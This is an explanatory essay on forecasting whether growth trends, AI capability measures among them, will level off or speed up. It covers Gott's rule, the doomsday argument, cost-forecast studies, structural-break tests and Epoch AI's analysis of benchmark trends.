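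Modis also uses the life cycles of successive technologies to estimate where the present lies on the envelope curve. In his model, they get longer until the midpoint and shorter after it. Kurzweil takes ever-shorter cycles as a sign of acceleration, whereas Modis takes them as a sign of exhaustion. In 2012 Modis applied the rule to Microsoft's Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest, Vista had lasted 57% as long, and Windows 7 looked set to last 53% as long. He concluded that Windows was between 69% and 80% exhausted. But Microsoft then left more than six years between Windows 10 and Windows 11, longer than the five between XP and Vista. Release dates depend on a company's marketing and mistakes as well as on technology, so they are weak evidence for either theory.

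### What would count against a successor

The claim that something new will take over can be made about any plateau, and it can never be refuted if it has no deadline. In the two successful handovers, the replacement was already working when the old technology reached its limit. The first jet aircraft flew in August 1939, four months after the last big propeller record, and IBM sold a chip with two processors in 2001, three years before clock speeds stalled. These cases suggest that the claim is doubtful if growth has slowed and no working replacement exists.

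Even a working replacement may not be enough. The X-15 was faster, but nobody wanted to pay to use it regularly. Jets beat the propeller record within six or seven years, so a fifty-year wait is strong evidence that the succession has ended. This conclusion rests on cost and demand, so it could change if someone found a reason to fly faster.

Anyone defending an exponential trend also has to keep to one quantity. Kurzweil's 2005 book listed clock speed among its exponential trends, with a doubling time of 2.7 years, just after that trend had broken. He could answer that his main measure was always calculations per dollar, which kept improving. That answer is legitimate because he had chosen the measure beforehand. But the plateau was real for anyone whose program had to do its steps one after another, since extra processors hardly help with that. Similarly, the top speed of crewed vehicles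 did not stall at 3,530 km/h, because the Apollo astronauts traveled at almost 40,000 km/h.

For AI, the test requires a named method that already works, a measure fixed in advance and a date. Reasoning models met the first condition, because OpenAI released them while the older type of model was still improving.

### What a list of famous cases can prove

Suppose experts predict 100 plateaus, and 80 arrive on time. If people retell all 20 failures but only two of the successes, a reader who sees those 22 cases will conclude that experts are wrong 91% of the time, although the true figure is 20%. A list of exponentials that someone expected to last forever would be biased the other way.

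The cases in the table above have this problem. Astral Codex Ten's "Hall Of Fame" contains only plateaus that someone announced too early, so it can't show how often such announcements are right. Modis retells the AIDS forecast that came true. MacEachern attributes the doomsday paper's long life to its theatrical date: people remembered the date, and the analysis with it. A 1960 paper whose hyperbola reached infinity "around 2027, give or take five years" would have had fewer readers.

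Famous cases show what can happen. A single plateau that arrived without warning refutes the claim that long-running exponentials never stop, and the solar industry is a counterexample to the claim that a slowdown is always near. Such cases also suggest where to look for causes, such as a physical limit like heat, a loss of customers, a change in behavior, or a stock of resources that turned out to be larger than anyone thought. But they can't show how often growth levels off, which requires a sample chosen without first looking at how each case ended.

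### Systematic tests

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, came close to assembling such a sample. They gathered yearly costs and production volumes for 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronic hardware and energy sources. They compared six proposed laws by hindcasting, which means testing each on held-out data from many starting dates.

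The two most accurate laws were Moore's and Wright's. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, but the two were hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially. If cost is B · x^(−w) and total production x grows as e^(gt), then cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law. Their policy implications differ, since under Wright's law a country can make a technology cheaper sooner by building more of it.

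The square root of the forecast error in the logarithm of cost rose linearly, typically by 2.5% for each year ahead.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, turned this into a formula. They modeled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: each year it moves by a constant trend plus a random shock of typical size S. Someone who estimates the trend from m past yearly changes and forecasts n years ahead makes two errors. The future shocks add up to a variance of nS². The estimated trend is also off, with a variance of S²/m, and the forecaster repeats that mistake n times over, which contributes n²S²/m. The total is

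variance of the forecast error = S² · (n + n²/m)

For short forecasts, the typical error grows roughly with the square root of n, the number of years ahead. Once n exceeds m, the number of years of past data, the error grows roughly in proportion to n. If yearly shocks are about 15%, a cost forecast based on 20 years of data is typically within a factor of 1.2 of the actual cost after one year, 1.8 after ten years and 2.6 after twenty. With five years of data, the ten-year factor is 2.3.

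They tested this on 53 technologies, making over 8,000 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead. The actual errors were somewhat larger than the simple formula predicts, because one year's shock tends to carry over into the next. After a correction for this, the errors of very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution, so a model that assumes no ceiling gave good estimates of forecast error up to 20 years ahead.

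These studies of technology costs are good evidence against expecting a plateau by default, but their samples are limited. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had shown no significant improvement, so their results apply only to technologies already known to be improving. Researchers also tend to collect cost data on products that succeeded. Many of the series are for chemicals and cover only a few decades, which is too short to catch most plateaus. The studies also measure only cost, which can keep halving until it nears the price of the raw materials. A speed record or a number of users may reach its limit much sooner.

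*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections from energy models of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell 15% a year. Meng and colleagues (2021) tested expert judgments about energy technologies and forecasts from statistical models like Farmer and Lafond's against costs observed in 2019. The models did better, but both sets of forecasts mostly underestimated progress.

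## Reasoning from the observer's own place in time

The cost studies use decades of records for dozens of technologies. A new trend has no such record, so some writers reason from its age instead. Others ask how likely it is that we, out of everyone who will ever look at the curve, happen to be looking just as it turns. Both kinds of argument produce a probability without examining the curve itself, and both depend heavily on assumptions that are easy to miss. For AI progress, versions of this reasoning give estimates from 2% to 75% for the chance that the trend ends within two years.

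### Gott's rule and Lindy's law

In 1969 J. Richard Gott, who later became an astrophysicist at Princeton, visited the Berlin Wall on holiday. The wall was eight years old. He hadn't come to see it go up or come down, so he treated his visit as a random moment in its life, with a 50% chance of being in the middle half. If a quarter of the wall's life had passed, it would last another 24 years. If three quarters had passed, it would last another two years and eight months. He told a friend that the wall's remaining life was between those two figures, and it fell 20 years later, as Gott (1997) recounts in *A grim reckoning*.

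He published the general rule in the journal *Nature* in May 1993. Let f be the share of a thing's total life that has passed when we look at it. If the moment is random, f is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and

remaining time = age · (1 − f) / f

The remaining time is less than some length x exactly when f is greater than age / (age + x). The chance of that is

P(remaining time < x) = x / (x + age)

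The chance that the remaining time is less than x is one half when x equals the age, so the median forecast is that a thing will last as long again as it already has. The chance is 1/40 when x is 1/39 of the age and 39/40 when x is 39 times the age, so the remaining time lies between those limits with 95% probability. For our species, which is about 200,000 years old, the range is 5,100 years to 7.8 million years.

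Many people know this idea as Lindy's law. In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander used it in an Astral Codex Ten post against critics who say that AI progress must soon level off. He argued that critics who have no model of what drives the trend should expect it to last about as long as it has lasted so far. For example, a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago will probably erupt in the next hour (by the formula, the chance is 60/70, or 86%), while one that last erupted 100,000 years ago is very unlikely to. He dates the AI trend from 2019, seven years earlier, and gives it a 22% chance of ending within two years.

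The arithmetic is right, since 2 / (2 + 7) is 0.222. But he also writes that a process continues as long again "on average", though seven years is the median. The average under this rule is infinite because the probability of lasting much longer falls too slowly. For example, a seven-year-old trend has a 2.5% chance of lasting another 273 years.

The starting date matters far more, and Alexander admits that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary.

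| What counts as the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per dollar, from about 1900 | 126 years | 1.6% |
| Language models since GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| The "scaling era" since 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| The faster growth of METR's time horizons since 2023 | 3 years | 40% |
| METR's chart, since its publication in March 2025 | about 1 year | 67% |

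Alexander's wording favors the fourth row. He says the clock should start when the trend last changed shape, and METR's doubling time has shortened since 2019. The last row follows from a restriction Gott put on his rule. He won't apply the rule to the age of the Universe, because intelligent observers appeared late and could see only part of its history. Similarly, nobody could look at METR's chart before METR drew it.

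Gott does not apply the rule at weddings, because the guests have come to see the marriage begin. Any chart in the news has the same problem. People look at a growth curve because something on it has just caught their attention, so the moment they look is not random.

### What a known age adds

Gott tested the rule on things that were going on when his paper came out on 27 May 1993. Of the 44 plays and musicals then running in New York, 40 had closed by 2007, all within the 95% limits. He also tested it on the 313 heads of state and government in office that day. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) counted 295 correct ranges and 17 wrong ones, with one case undecided, a success rate of 94.55%. Most of the individual successes are weak evidence, since the upper limit is 1,521 times the lower one. The overall rate is better evidence, but it shows only that 27 May 1993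 was an ordinary day for the world's leaders as a group.

P. Buch, one of the critics who answered Gott in *Nature* in 1994, pointed out that Gott's rule fails for anything that decays at a known constant rate, such as an excited atom. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, gives the example of an atom that has lasted 15 minutes, when such atoms last 20 minutes on average. Gott's rule gives it a 20% chance of surviving another hour. The true chance is 5%, because an atom's age doesn't affect how likely it is to decay in the next hour. Gott replied that his rule was for cases where the decay rate is unknown.

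Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, then worked out what the rule assumes. Let S(T) be the probability, judged beforehand, that a thing of this kind lasts at least a time T. Learning its present age rules out every shorter life and tells us nothing else, so

P(remaining time > x) = S(age + x) / S(age)

This formula no longer depends on the random moment of observation. It agrees with Gott's rule at every age only if S(T) is proportional to 1/T. That means half of the things that reach any given age also reach twice that age. It also means that the risk of ending falls with age, from about one in seven per year in a trend's seventh year to about one in seventy per year in its seventieth.

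Caves accepts Gott's rule as the best available guess when a thing has no identifiable time scale. But most human affairs have one. In 1993 *Nature* was 123 years old, so Gott's rule gave it a 50% chance of publishing for at least another 123 years. If an established journal instead faces a constant risk of closing, with an average life of 60 years, the chance is 13%. Caves doesn't insist on 60 years, but he argues that loyalty to institutions, and their management, change over a generation or a lifetime, and that a forecast should allow for this.

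In 1999 Caves also listed the 24 dogs that belonged to members of his department. For each of the six that were over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 at two-to-one odds that the dog would not live to twice its age. By Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of doing so, and accepting all six bets would have given Gott an expected profit of $3,000, but he declined. In a second paper, also called *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) reports that all six dogs had died.

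Gott answers that the oldest dogs are special by definition, and that his rule works for a dog picked at random. Caves agrees, but objects that Gott uses the rule to make forecasts for individual things whose age he knows. Half of all dogs are in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't mean a particular ten-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching twenty.

The Chicago Cubs' longer wait for a title illustrates the same point. In June 2008 the baseball team hadn't won the World Series for 99 years, and Caves noted that Gott's rule gave an even chance of at least 99 more. The Cubs won in 2016. If the 30 clubs had equal chances every season, the probability of a Cubs win by then would have been 26%, against about 8% under Gott's rule.

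Gott's better reply is that a thing may have a time scale, but he often doesn't know what it is. He borrows an example from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A traveler arrives in an unfamiliar town, and the first tram he sees is number 100. If the trams are numbered from 1 upwards, there is an even chance that the town has at least 200. This is a sensible answer for someone who knows nothing about towns, and in that case Gott and Caves end up with the same formula.

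Gott also accepts that more knowledge gives better forecasts. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. The terms of his predecessors narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the Constitution's two-term limit and the chances of re-election, death and impeachment narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton served 2,795 more days.

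For AI progress, the record of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond used for their forecasts corresponds to the list of earlier presidents, and what we know about money, chips and electricity corresponds to the Constitution. Alexander says that understanding the process is the best method and that Lindy's law is for true ignorance. His 22% is therefore a reasonable reply to someone who insists, without giving a reason, that the trend must bend now, but it is a poor forecast for anyone who knows how AI developers pay for their computers.

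### Most users arrive late

Gott's rule assumes that observers are spread evenly over time, but the users of a growing technology are not. Suppose the number of people who have ever used something doubles every year until some unknown end. About half of all its users will then join in the last year and 87.5% in the last three, by the same arithmetic that Price used for scientists. On a chart of ten doublings, the knee appears where the curve has reached 10% of its final height, so 90% of users joined after this apparent takeoff.

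Gott similarly remarks that most people are born in centuries with large populations, and since people make discoveries, most people also live in centuries full of discoveries. So living among many inventions is not a sign that our time is the turning point.

This uneven spread also changes the forecast. A user picked at random from the whole history has an even chance of being in the first half of the list. So there is an even chance that at least as many people will join in the future as have joined already, and that takes one doubling time, d. More generally,

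P(growth ends within x) = 1 − 2^(−x/d)

If the number of people who follow AI has doubled every year, a randomly chosen follower would estimate a 75% chance that this growth ends within two years, whether the trend is seven or seventy years old.

If every user in history made this forecast, 75% of them would be right, because 75% of them join in the last two years. But if the growth lasts 20 years, everyone who joined in the first 18 would have made the same forecast and been wrong, with nothing in the forecast to show them the error. The 75% applies to users as a whole, so someone who wants to know about a particular date needs evidence about that date.

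### The typical adopter of an S-curve

When adoption follows a logistic curve, the median adopter joins when half of the eventual users have joined. That is the midpoint t0, which is also the strict inflection point. Half of all adopters join between 25% and 75% of the ceiling. Using the straight-line form of the logistic, ln(A / (K − A)) = r(t − t0), the curve is at 25% when r(t − t0) is −ln 3 and at 75% when it is +ln 3. The time between the two is

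2 ln 3 / r ≈ 2.2 / r

or 3.2 of the early doubling times. For a product whose users at first doubled every year, half of all customers join within 19 months of the inflection point, on one side or the other.

So it is unsurprising for an adopter to live near the inflection point of an S-curve. Because yearly gains are largest there, these adopters are also the most likely to announce a takeoff, even though the percentage growth rate is already falling.

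A customer who knows only that they are a typical adopter can draw a rough conclusion about the ceiling as well. They have an even chance of being in the second half of the list, so there is an even chance that the ceiling is less than twice the current number of users. (Early logistic fits tend toward the same figure, but because of errors in fitting.)

Both results are easy to override. For a household appliance, the number of households gives a better estimate of the ceiling than any reasoning about typical buyers. Analysts, investors and programmers usually adopt early, so they are not typical adopters. The result also depends on what we sample. If we pick a random year of use instead of a random joining date, and the product stays in use for decades after everyone has it, the typical user is well into the plateau.

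### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to the whole human species. The physicist Brandon Carter thought of it first but didn't publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie set it out in print in 1989. Leslie asks us to assume that our own position is fairly typical. If humanity survives for millions of years and settles the galaxy, we are among the very first people who will ever live. If it dies out soon, our position is typical, because population growth has put a large share of all human lives in the present. Leslie wrote that up to 30% of them were being lived at that moment, which is too high. About 8 billion people are alive now out of more than 100 billion ever born, or roughly 8%.

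The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a worked example in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book on reasoning about observers. Suppose there are only two possibilities. Either 200 billion humans will ever live, to which we give a probability of 5%, or 200 trillion will, to which we give 95%. Each of us has a birth rank, our place in the order in which humans are born, and Bostrom puts ours at about 60 billion. If we are a random draw from all humans, the chance of having exactly that rank is one in 200 billion in the first case and one in 200 trillion in the second. The evidence therefore favors the smaller total by a factor of 1,000:

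0.05 × 1,000 / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95) = 0.98

The probability that humanity ends early has risen from 5% to 98% without any new evidence about threats such as asteroids or weapons. Leslie cautions that the argument only shifts the probability one starts with. Someone who began with a probability of one in a million for the smaller total would end at one in a thousand.

Gott's version leaves out the starting probabilities, which Bostrom considers a fatal flaw. Its results also depend heavily on whether it is applied to births or years. If 60 billion people have been born so far, Gott's rule gives an even chance of fewer than 60 billion more births and a 75% chance of fewer than 180 billion. A steady population of 12 billion people who each live for 80 years would take 1,200 years to reach 180 billion births. Applied to years instead, the rule gives a species 200,000 years old only a 0.6% chance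 of ending within that time.

Bostrom accepts the calculation but questions the premise behind its two likelihoods. This premise, which he calls the self-sampling assumption, is that we should reason as if we were a random sample from all the observers in our reference class. The conclusion follows only if people in the distant future belong to that class, and it's unclear why they should. In a later chapter, *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, he separates respectable uses of such reasoning from paradoxical ones by how much they depend on the choice of reference class. A result in cosmology or traffic analysis is sound if it holds for almost any reasonable class, but the doomsday argument needs one particular class.

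The self-indication assumption, which treats our existence as evidence for a world with many observers, cancels this shift. In the example, it makes the larger total 1,000 times more likely to contain us, which offsets the factor of 1,000 from our birth rank and leaves the probability at 5%. Caves's correction to Gott has the same structure, because things that last longer are more likely to be in progress when we come across them. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, accepts the self-indication assumption, while Bostrom thinks the doomsday argument fails for other reasons. Because careful philosophers disagree about a step that moves the answer from 98% to 5%, an observer's rank should carry very little weight in a forecast about any real curve.

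### Whether our own time could be special

MacAskill, a philosopher then at Oxford, examines the claim that we live at the most influential time in history. The philosopher Derek Parfit had called our period the "hinge of history". MacAskill defines the most influential time as the one when a given amount of money or effort can do the most good, and asks how likely we are to be among the million most influential people who will ever live.

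He starts from the self-sampling assumption. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the claim's prior probability (its probability before looking at evidence) is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in a hundred million. Raising that second figure to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. A good clinical trial that just passes the usual test of significance gives a factor of about three.

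Long odds alone don't refute a claim, as MacAskill shows with playing cards. Any particular order of a shuffled pack is astronomically unlikely, yet we believe the order we see. But if the cards come out in perfect order, from the two of clubs upwards, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. "I live at the most important moment ever" is like the perfect order because it has an obvious rival explanation, which is that we have reasoned badly because present events are vivid to us and future ones are unknown.

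His example is Li Si, a minister in ancient China, who urged the king of Qin to conquer the other states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The example is only partly convincing as a case of bias, because Qin did unify China soon afterwards, so Li Si had spotted a real opportunity. He was wrong about how rare it was, since later dynasties reunified the country several times.

*The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen, 2022) identifies a mistake in how this prior handles uncertainty. Let N be the number of people still to come, in millions. If we are unsure of N, the prior should be the average of 1/N over the possibilities, which can be vastly larger than 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last generation. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 / 7,700, or about one in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of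 magnitude more than one in a million trillion. MacAskill avoids this by defining the claim to include a huge future population. But Parfit thought our time decisive because humanity might not survive it, so this definition excludes the cases that worried him.

MacAskill's other argument is that people's influence has grown with their knowledge, so later generations will probably be more influential than we are. Mogensen replies that this would also make us more influential than everyone before us, and the self-sampling assumption should make us doubt that too. Ord had suggested a different prior that gives earlier people a better chance of being the most influential. MacAskill rejects it in a note, partly because it depends too much on the choice of reference class and would have implied that the most influential people had very probably already lived.

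### Growth that cannot last

The counterargument MacAskill takes most seriously is about growth and doesn't assume a random observer. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, sets it out in *This Can't Go On*. If the world economy grew by 2% a year, doubling every 35 years, it would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. Our galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and 8,200 years is too short to leave it, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

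Growth can continue at its present pace for at most about 82 more centuries, so ours is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries ever. Karnofsky expects one of three futures: growth fades, it explodes until it hits some limit, or a catastrophe ends it. He charts the same data twice. The chart that starts in 1950 shows steady growth, while the one that starts in 5000 BC shows a line that turns almost vertical.

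Many readers objected that value can grow without using more matter, since a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky grants the point. Suppose that one second of the greatest happiness were worth a year of today's world output, and that every atom in the galaxy were a person who enjoyed a whole year of such seconds. Growth of 2% a year would pass even this level in 9,150 years. (He puts ten times too many seconds in a year, and the right number gives about 9,000 years.) He says his argument puts the burden of proof on those who expect a pattern a couple of centuries old to continue for another hundred centuries, but was never a proof that this is impossible.

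MacAskill uses a similar calculation and agrees that the present is highly unusual. Someone who sees only a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of very fast growth should see at least a 10% chance that it falls in the next 10,000 years or so. But if that 10% is spread evenly over a hundred centuries, our own century gets a one in a thousand chance, which is small but not negligible.

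Karnofsky's calculation is more useful on faster curves, where the limit is close. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing by 65% a year, it would equal today's entire world output, roughly $100 trillion, in about 12 years. Gott's rule gives a seven-year-old trend a 37% chance of lasting another 12 years, which is plainly too high here because growth must slow well before then. The limit applies to spending but not to what AI systems can do, because researchers also find ways to get more from each dollar.

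We can't tell from this argument whether growth will speed up or slow down next. A growth rate that can't last may rise before it falls, so "this cannot go on" supports a takeoff no better than a plateau. It is also disputed whether the world economy has been speeding up at all over the long run, and a fitted curve that reaches infinity this century, like one that Karnofsky cites, deserves as much caution as von Foerster's formula.

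For an ordinary claim about a curve, the useful part of MacAskill's method is estimating how often such turning points happen. If comparable series have a lasting change in growth rate about once every 20 years, the chance that one happened in any given year is about 5%. This is a better starting point than Gott's rule or a prior based on the share of all future people, because it comes from counting changes rather than guessing who is observing.

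### Announcements follow surprises

People announce turning points when a curve has just surprised them, not at random moments. Willison wrote about an inflection point weeks after two strong coding models came out, and Huang declared one on the day NVIDIA published record results. Even when the growth rate is steady, some readings will land well above the trend by chance, and those are the ones that prompt people to announce a turning point.

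Suppose, using invented but reasonable numbers, that observers follow 100 growth curves, and in a given year the growth rate has truly risen on five of them. A reading lands more than one standard deviation above the old trend about 16% of the time when the growth rate has not changed and 80% of the time when it has risen. If someone announces a takeoff after every such reading, the 95 unchanged curves produce about 15 announcements and the five changed ones produce four. Only four of the 19 announcements, or 21%, are correct, even though each was based on a real reading well above the old trend.

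So an announcement prompted by a good reading raises the probability from 5% to only about 21%. The reading that prompted the claim can't be counted again as evidence for it. Searching past data for the date that makes the change look sharpest weakens the evidence further. Claims of a plateau are selected in the same way, since they tend to follow a disappointing product, and a true claim can be selected as easily as a false one.

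The probability should change as new readings come in. If the next one is also more than one standard deviation above the old trend, about three of the four true cases will remain, but only two or three of the 15 false ones, so the chance that the claim is right rises to 57%. After a third such reading it is 87%. These figures assume that each reading's error is independent. Measurements of successive AI models on one set of tasks don't meet that condition, because a flaw in the tasks can push all of them the same way. Three high readings from one test are therefore weaker evidence than one high reading from each of three different tests.

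## Testing whether growth has sped up

When several readings in a row land above the old trend, an analyst can compare two models of the whole record, one with a constant growth rate and one in which the rate rose at some date. The result depends on the choice of scale, curves and date. Someone who makes these choices after looking at the data can find a speed-up in almost any noisy series, so the analyst needs to make them beforehand.

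### The procedure

1. Choose a scale on which steady progress is a straight line. For people, dollars or hours that is the logarithm. For an index such as ECI, which its makers built to have equal steps, it is the index itself.
2. Write down the rival curves.
3. Settle how to choose the breakpoint, the date at which the trend may change. Either name a date for a reason outside the series, such as the launch of a new technology, or state the range of dates to search and accept a stricter test.
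4. Fit every curve to the same data.
5. Penalize each curve for its extra parameters.
6. Compare the curves' forecasts on later data.

Let y be the logarithm to base 2 of the quantity, so that one unit of y is one doubling. Four curves cover most claims:

- The straight line y = a + bt has a constant growth rate, b.
- The line with one breakpoint, y = a + bt + c · max(0, t − B), has growth rate b before the date B and b + c after it.
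- The quadratic y = a + bt + ct² has a growth rate that rises by the same amount every month.
- The hyperbola y = a − k · log₂(T − t) is the runaway curve that von Foerster fitted to population.

The last three can fit the same past data almost equally well but give different forecasts. After a breakpoint, the growth rate stays at its new value, whereas on the other two curves it keeps rising.

Extra parameters always improve the fit to old data, even when the added bend only follows noise. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this:

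BIC = n · ln(RSS / n) + k · ln n

Here n is the number of readings, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of parameters. The preferred curve is the one with the lowest BIC. With 18 readings, each parameter adds 2.9 to the BIC. A line with a breakpoint has two more parameters than a straight line (the date of the break and the change in slope), so its BIC is lower only if it cuts the RSS by at least 27%.

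A harder test is to compare the curves' forecasts. In an *expanding window*, the analyst fits every curve to the first few readings and records each curve's forecast error over, say, the next six months. The analyst then adds one more reading, refits the curves, and repeats the process until the data run out. If a curve bends only to follow noise, the bend usually makes its forecasts worse.

### A worked example

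Suppose a quantity has doubled every seven months for years. The six latest readings, taken two months apart, suggest that it now doubles every 3.5 months. On a logarithmic scale, the slope would have risen from 0.143 to 0.286 doublings a month, an increase of 0.143. Readings typically land half a doubling above or below the trend, a factor of about 1.4.

The standard error of the new slope is the typical error that noise alone would cause. It equals the scatter divided by the square root of the summed squared distances of the dates from their average. The six dates lie one, three and five months on either side of their average, so

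standard error = 0.5 / √(25 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 + 25) = 0.5 / √70 = 0.06 doublings a month

The change is therefore 2.4 standard errors, ignoring the error in the old rate, which is small after years of data. By convention, a change counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because noise alone produces a change that large only 5% of the time. This change would pass if the analyst had named its date beforehand.

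Even then, the change passes only because the analyst knows the scatter from the long record. If the analyst had to estimate the scatter from the six new readings alone, the threshold would be 2.8 standard errors and the change would fail.

### The cost of searching for the date

People usually choose the date to test after seeing a bend in the chart, which amounts to trying every date and keeping the one with the strongest result. The standard test for this case computes the statistic at every candidate date, typically leaving out the first and last 15% of the record, and compares the largest value with a higher threshold than it would need if the date had been chosen in advance.

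Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, corrected a table of these thresholds that he had published ten years earlier. The serious mistake affected tests of eight coefficients at once, which gave false alarms 8.4% of the time instead of 5%. He recomputed the other thresholds with ten times as many simulations. For a single coefficient, the threshold for the squared ratio is 8.68, or 2.95 standard errors. Anatolyev and Kosenok (2009), in *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test*, calculated it without simulation and got 8.86, or 2.98 standard errors. The threshold is therefore about three standard errors, and a change of 2.4 falls short.

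An analyst who searches the middle 70% of a record for a change in growth rate, using a threshold of 1.96 standard errors instead of three, will find a "significant" change about 40% of the time even when the rate is constant.

Andrews derived these thresholds for data without a trend, but in a growth curve the explanatory variable is time, which trends by definition. For a line that may bend but not jump, with independent errors, the threshold is lower, at about 2.5 standard errors. Errors that carry over from one reading to the next raise it again. The safest way to set the threshold is to generate several thousand artificial series with a constant growth rate and the same dates and noise as the real one, run the whole search on each, and use the value that only 5% of them exceed.

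BIC also penalizes the search by counting the date as a parameter, but its penalty is mild on short records. With 18 readings, BIC favors a bend at roughly 2.4 standard errors. It becomes as strict as Andrews's threshold only at about 77 readings, and few disputed curves have that many.

Forcing the new line to start exactly where the old one ends makes the example look much more certain than it is. With six readings, the change comes out at 4.2 standard errors instead of 2.4. Suppose the quantity had only jumped by one doubling at the first new reading and then carried on at the old rate. The jump would make the forced line steeper, giving a doubling time of 3.6 months, nearly the same as if the growth rate had doubled. The fit should therefore estimate the new line's level as well as its slope.

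### How many more readings would settle it

In the next table, the growth rate is assumed to have doubled, and a new reading arrives every two months. The last two columns give the chance that the test detects the change.

| New readings | Months they span | Expected size of the change, in standard errors | Detected, date named beforehand | Detected, date searched for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 2.4 | 67% | 29% |
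| 7 | 12 | 3.0 | 86% | 53% |
| 8 | 14 | 3.7 | 96% | 77% |
| 9 | 16 | 4.4 | 99% | 93% |

With six readings, a search would miss a real doubling of the growth rate more than two-thirds of the time. Finding no speed-up in a short record is therefore weak evidence that growth is steady. Three more readings, or six more months, would usually settle the question.

Waiting longer helps more than measuring more often. With six readings spread over 20 months, the change would be 4.8 standard errors, compared with 3.1 for twelve readings over the original ten months.

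### Epoch AI's test of four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI applied most of this procedure to four measures of AI progress: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index for WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, one was a line that could bend at a single date, and five curved steadily upward. The eighth was a pair of independent lines, one for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models.

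Epoch scored the curves with an expanding window that began in January 2024 for time horizons, in January 2025 for WeirdML, and between those dates for the other two. Its main score, chosen in advance, was the error over the following six months. Epoch then dropped one observation at a time to see whether the best-scoring curve changed.

The pair of lines forecast best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the upward curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch concluded that progress had sped up but could not determine the new rate.

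WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

*WeirdML Time Horizons*, a separate analysis by the benchmark's creator, agrees with the WeirdML result. It converts the benchmark's scores into time horizons, using language models to estimate how long each task would take a person. The horizons doubled every 4.8 months, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.8, and the creator saw no kink in 2024. By the paper's figures, the horizon doubled about every five months from GPT-4 in June 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year later. It more than tripled in the three months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet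 and o1-preview in September 2024, then doubled every six or seven months until Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That looks like a jump rather than a steeper slope, although the first rate is uncertain because GPT-4's horizon could have been anywhere from 4 to 51 minutes.

The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks. It cannot test this with its data, because few benchmarks outside these fields span enough generations of models.

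The ECI forecasts run from June 2024 to April 2026, which leaves room for only three or four non-overlapping six-month periods. The four measures also score many of the same models, and WeirdML is one of the benchmarks in ECI, so agreement among three of the measures is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. Epoch split the models by type rather than by a date found by searching, but it already knew how well reasoning models had turned out.

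Two ECI records set since then allow a small out-of-sample test. A least-squares line through the 11 record-setting reasoning models up to March 2026, using the scores that Epoch AI publishes, rises by 13.4 points a year. It predicts 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April and 161.1 for Claude Fable 5 in June. The actual scores were 161.7 and 162.5, so the faster pace continued. But a single line through all 16 record-setters since GPT-4 predicts 158.5 and 160.2, only about a point worse, and each score has a margin of error of around three points. The single line does well because the jump to reasoning models steepens it, though it misses GPT-4's score by almost nine points. Two new records are therefore too few to show whether growth sped up or kept the same pace throughout.

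### When more releases look like faster progress

Developers release models more often than they used to, and this alone can steepen the line on a chart of record-setting models. Suppose capability grows at a constant pace, but developers switch from releasing a model every six months to every month. The best available model is then half a month out of date on average instead of three months. The record gains an extra two and a half months' worth of progress, so the line is steeper while the schedule is changing.

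Noise makes this worse, because the chart keeps only the highest reading. If six equally good models come out instead of one, and each measurement has a standard deviation of half a doubling, the highest reading will be 0.63 doublings too high on average. That would make a time horizon look 55% longer even though no model had improved.

Epoch drew a line between successive records and measured how well the curves fit day by day, so that months with many releases did not count for more. Another version used every main numbered release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not it set a record, which guards against keeping only scores that were high by luck. The conclusions held in both versions.

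### METR's doubling times by period

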